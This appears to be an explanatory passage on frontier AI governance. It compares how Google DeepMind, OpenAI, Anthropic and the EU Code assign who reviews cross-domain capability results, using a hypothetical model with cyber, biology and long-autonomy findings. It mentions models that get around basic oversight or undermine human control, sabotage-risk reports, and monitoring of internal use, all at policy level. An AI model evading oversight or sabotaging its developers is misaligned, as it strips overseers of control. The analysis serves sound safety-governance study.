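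A company can also have specialists measure each capability once for all the domain teams, as nuclear engineers do for a shared power supply. A central reviewer (one person or a committee) would then read the findings together. For the invented model, the reviewer would see a near miss in biology, a High rating in cyber and a three-day run. The reviewer could then ask the biology and cyber teams for a joint test, in which the cyber team builds the mock server and the autonomy specialists supply the harness.

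The reviewer can block the release if the company has given them a veto. Otherwise, they can only give advice and have to convince an executive to stop it.

The reviewer also depends on what the teams write down. If the biology report contains only "below threshold", the reviewer can't tell a score of 47 from a score of 12. The biology team has to report the score, its uncertainty and the test conditions, including how long the testers let the model run. A subtler risk is that the domain teams become less careful because they expect the reviewer to catch whatever they miss.

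### Models that stay inside the company

Classification can also decide whether any safeguards on use apply inside the company. Google DeepMind sets out what has to be in place before it accepts the risk of a model at each kind of level:

| Level the model reaches | Security for the model's weights | Safeguards for external release | Safeguards for high-risk internal use | Safeguards for further development |
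| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misuse: CBRN, cyber or manipulation | Required | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Machine learning research | Required, usually at a higher level | Required | Required | Not required |
| Stealth and situational awareness | Required, at a level DeepMind judges adequate | Required, unless harmful tendencies are very unlikely | Required, with the same exception | Not required |

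DeepMind says that the deployments that could lead to severe harm differ between the misuse and research categories. This makes sense if the danger in the misuse categories is a malicious customer, because a model that stays inside the company has no customers. DeepMind considers background checks and access restrictions enough to deal with staff who might misuse a model.

Suppose the company gives the hypothetical model only to its own engineers instead of selling it. Under DeepMind's rules, a model at the cyber level would need secure weights, but not safeguards on how staff use it. It would need those safeguards only if it also reached a level for research or stealth and the use was high-risk.

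The stealth level is the natural place for this capability. A model reaches that level when it understands its situation and can get around basic oversight well enough that DeepMind "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". A model that is skilled at hacking and can work for three days probably should qualify, but whether it does depends on whether evaluators count hacking as a way around oversight. If they test mainly whether a model can hide its intentions, a very good hacker that fails this test could stay below the level, and no rule would require monitoring of its internal use.

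Timing is also a problem. DeepMind commits to a full capability assessment before it first deploys a new frontier model externally. It also runs its risk process on versions of a model during development, but only "as appropriate", so a model that the company never plans to release has no equivalent deadline.

OpenAI keeps the same model in the cyber category. The Preparedness Framework covers significant agents that only staff use if they represent a substantial advance in capability, and the Safety Advisory Group decides doubtful cases. On the stricter reading of the framework, a High cyber rating then requires protections against misalignment if internal use is large-scale. The cyber result alone could therefore require internal safeguards at OpenAI, while at DeepMind the model would also have to qualify under another category. Neither rule reliably covers a small team running tests, roughly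 the situation before the Hugging Face incident.

In February 2026, Anthropic's policy required a case about misalignment risks once a model could automate entry-level research. Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that ruling it out was becoming harder and more subjective than the company would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, because it had promised one for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. A rule like this produces some unnecessary reports, but the analysis no longer depends on judging the threshold correctly.

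### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is the best-documented example of a central reviewer. It reviews test results and safeguards and approves the threat model for each Tracked Category, so it could in principle insist that the biology threat model include hacking and long autonomous runs.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has no veto. According to OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee makes every final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who settles any decision the group has to make. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review leadership's decisions, and the board can reverse them.

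The group had both the cyber and autonomy results for GPT-5.3-Codex and still agreed that the model lacked long-range autonomy. Whether or not that was correct, it shows that a reviewer can consider both sets of results together and reach a judgement that outsiders find hard to accept.

The group also relies on other people to produce the evidence, and OpenAI changed who they were in the summer of 2026. In July, *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) reported that an executive in charge of both research and safety would replace the departing head of safety. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) covered an August Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. That team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed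 ways to contain them. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the team's work went to senior staff in existing teams, with separate owners for biology and cyber.

OpenAI denied the Financial Times report on 18 August. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told TNW, adding that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical capabilities, and AI self-improvement. All reported to Saachi Jain, whom the spokesperson called head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report. The two accounts conflict over whether the team still exists, but in both, OpenAI had divided the work by subject.

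For a capability that affects every domain, how the work is divided by subject matters more than the team's name. The three subjects OpenAI listed are its three Tracked Categories, which don't include long-range autonomy. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness since February, moved to work on the implications of AI that improves itself. If OpenAI had the invented model under this arrangement, the biology and cyber leads would each have a result to report, but someone above them, either Jain or the Safety Advisory Group, would have to notice the three days.

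There is a reasonable case for dividing the work this way. TNW points out that people can file warnings with a central team without acting on them, and that the team's analysts may sit far from the engineers who build the models. A biology lead who works alongside those engineers can get a safeguard changed in an afternoon. But the leads may belong to the teams that want to ship the product, and none of them sees every domain.

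OpenAI slowed Astra's development in August, after the reported breakup, so somebody there could still hold back a model. The company hasn't said who made that decision, which would be useful to know because a cyber lead acting on a clear cyber result is the easy case for any of these arrangements. We can't tell from Astra's rating whether the company would have caught a danger that appeared only when someone combined two leads' findings.

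### Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the EU Code

Google DeepMind covers governance in one short paragraph. It says responsibilities are clearly defined and allocated "across all levels of the organization", with legal, compliance and safety reviews and escalation procedures. Elsewhere it leaves decisions about remaining risk to "the appropriate governance function". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a review by a member of GovAI's team, objects that this doesn't establish who makes which decision, who can block a deployment or what happens when teams disagree. DeepMind may have good answers internally, but it has gone furthest towards assessing autonomy in every domain, and that approach most needs a named person to check that each assessment was done.

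Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is closer to a central reviewer with authority. Under version 2 of the company's policy, the officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether to deploy it. The officer therefore saw the results for every category, though a single person can miss things that a committee would catch.

Version 3 added Risk Reports, which quantify risk across all the models that Anthropic has deployed. Their writers have a reason to combine findings across categories, because separate verdicts wouldn't add up to an overall estimate. In April 2026, Anthropic also gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, the power to request external review of these reports and to approve the reviewers. Without outside approval, a company could choose lenient reviewers. Anthropic has also expanded the channels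 for staff to report breaches of the policy, and staff can now ask informally whether something might be a breach.

The EU's Code of Practice is more specific about which roles should be independent of each other. It separates four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. A developer is presumed to comply if the executives who run activities such as research or product development own the risks those activities create, and at least one executive who runs no such activities handles support and monitoring. A board committee or another independent body oversees the whole process, and someone such as a head of internal audit provides assurance.

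This keeps risk work close to the engineers while having someone outside check it. It would also limit the role of an executive in charge of both research and safety, like the one Chen described at OpenAI. Such a person could own the risks, but a developer relying on that presumption would need someone else to monitor the risks. But the Code assigns owners to risks rather than to capabilities, so someone is responsible for autonomy only as part of loss of control or another listed risk.

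OpenAI's public response to the Code, its Frontier Governance Framework, makes OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for compliance and gives that company's board oversight of systemic risk. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's law. OpenAI refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who decides on deployment. A regulator can therefore tell which company is liable, but not which executive would be responsible for noticing that a near miss in biology had become more serious.

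The framework also lists a Head of Preparedness among the people who can propose changes to it. OpenAI published the framework in May, about two months before Scandinaro's reported move. The August statement that TNW quoted doesn't mention the role.

### Bottleneck or formality

One objection to central review is that the same few people have to review everything. If new models and updates arrive every few weeks, reviewers either delay them or skim the reports. Teams under pressure may start describing large changes as minor to avoid the wait.

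Developers already limit when a full review is required. OpenAI's process applies only if a deployment could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks an existing safeguards report doesn't address. The company can also reuse old safeguards for new models, and its Safety Advisory Group can fast-track urgent cases. DeepMind repeats its full assessment for a new version only if the version is meaningfully more capable and the change could undermine the earlier reasons for accepting the risk.

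These filters could miss the hypothetical model. If the previous version scored 45 in biology and could work for two hours, the new one would look like a minor update in biology, and a filter based on closeness to domain thresholds would skip a model that needs review. The filter should also send reviewers any model whose autonomy or cyber skill has jumped, even if no domain score has changed much.

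Doing more of the work in advance would also help. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which adapts practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, recommends doing risk management before the final training run to reduce the burden. A reviewer could agree with the teams beforehand that any model rated High in cyber skill and within 5 points of the biology threshold will need a joint test, so that nobody has to argue about whether to run one when the results come in.

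Committees are too slow for emergencies. A default rule works better, such as OpenAI's 30-minute limit for clearing a serious alert. With such a rule, the person on call doesn't need to be responsible for biology, cyber or autonomy, or to persuade whoever is.

The objection that central review can become a formality is harder to answer. If executives appoint the reviewers, renew their terms and can decide without them, the reviewers may learn to recommend what the executives will accept. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which compares AI companies' safety practices, recommended that OpenAI remove its leadership's ability to override the Safety Advisory Group.

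A veto would make the group harder to ignore but worsen the bottleneck, and leadership would still choose the members. It might be better to let leadership override the group but require the company to send written reasons to the board and publish them. OpenAI already records the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for very sensitive information. It also promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, but not specifically to disclose when leadership has overruled the group.

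Outsiders can make it harder for a process to remain a formality. In November 2026 OpenAI announced a pilot that places four organisations inside the company: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes their task as evaluating alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. All of these apply across the harm domains, so the assessors could help where OpenAI's division of work by subject is weakest. But according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that chief executive Sam Altman had promised.

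Internal and external reviewers also need staff who are willing to say that something looks wrong. Teams rarely track dangers that fall between their responsibilities, and reviewers often learn of these because an engineer mentions something outside their own job. In October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired, wrote to the Safety Advisory Group, the board's Safety and Security Committee and the Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they maintain that they acted within the company's norms and warn that their dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. They asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. This is one side of a dispute, but the request seems sensible whoever is right about the firings.

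Even an advisory reviewer would probably be better than none. In the case of the hypothetical model, the reviewer could request the joint test even without the power to block the release. If the chief executive still wanted to sell the model without biology safeguards, the score of 55 would already be on record.
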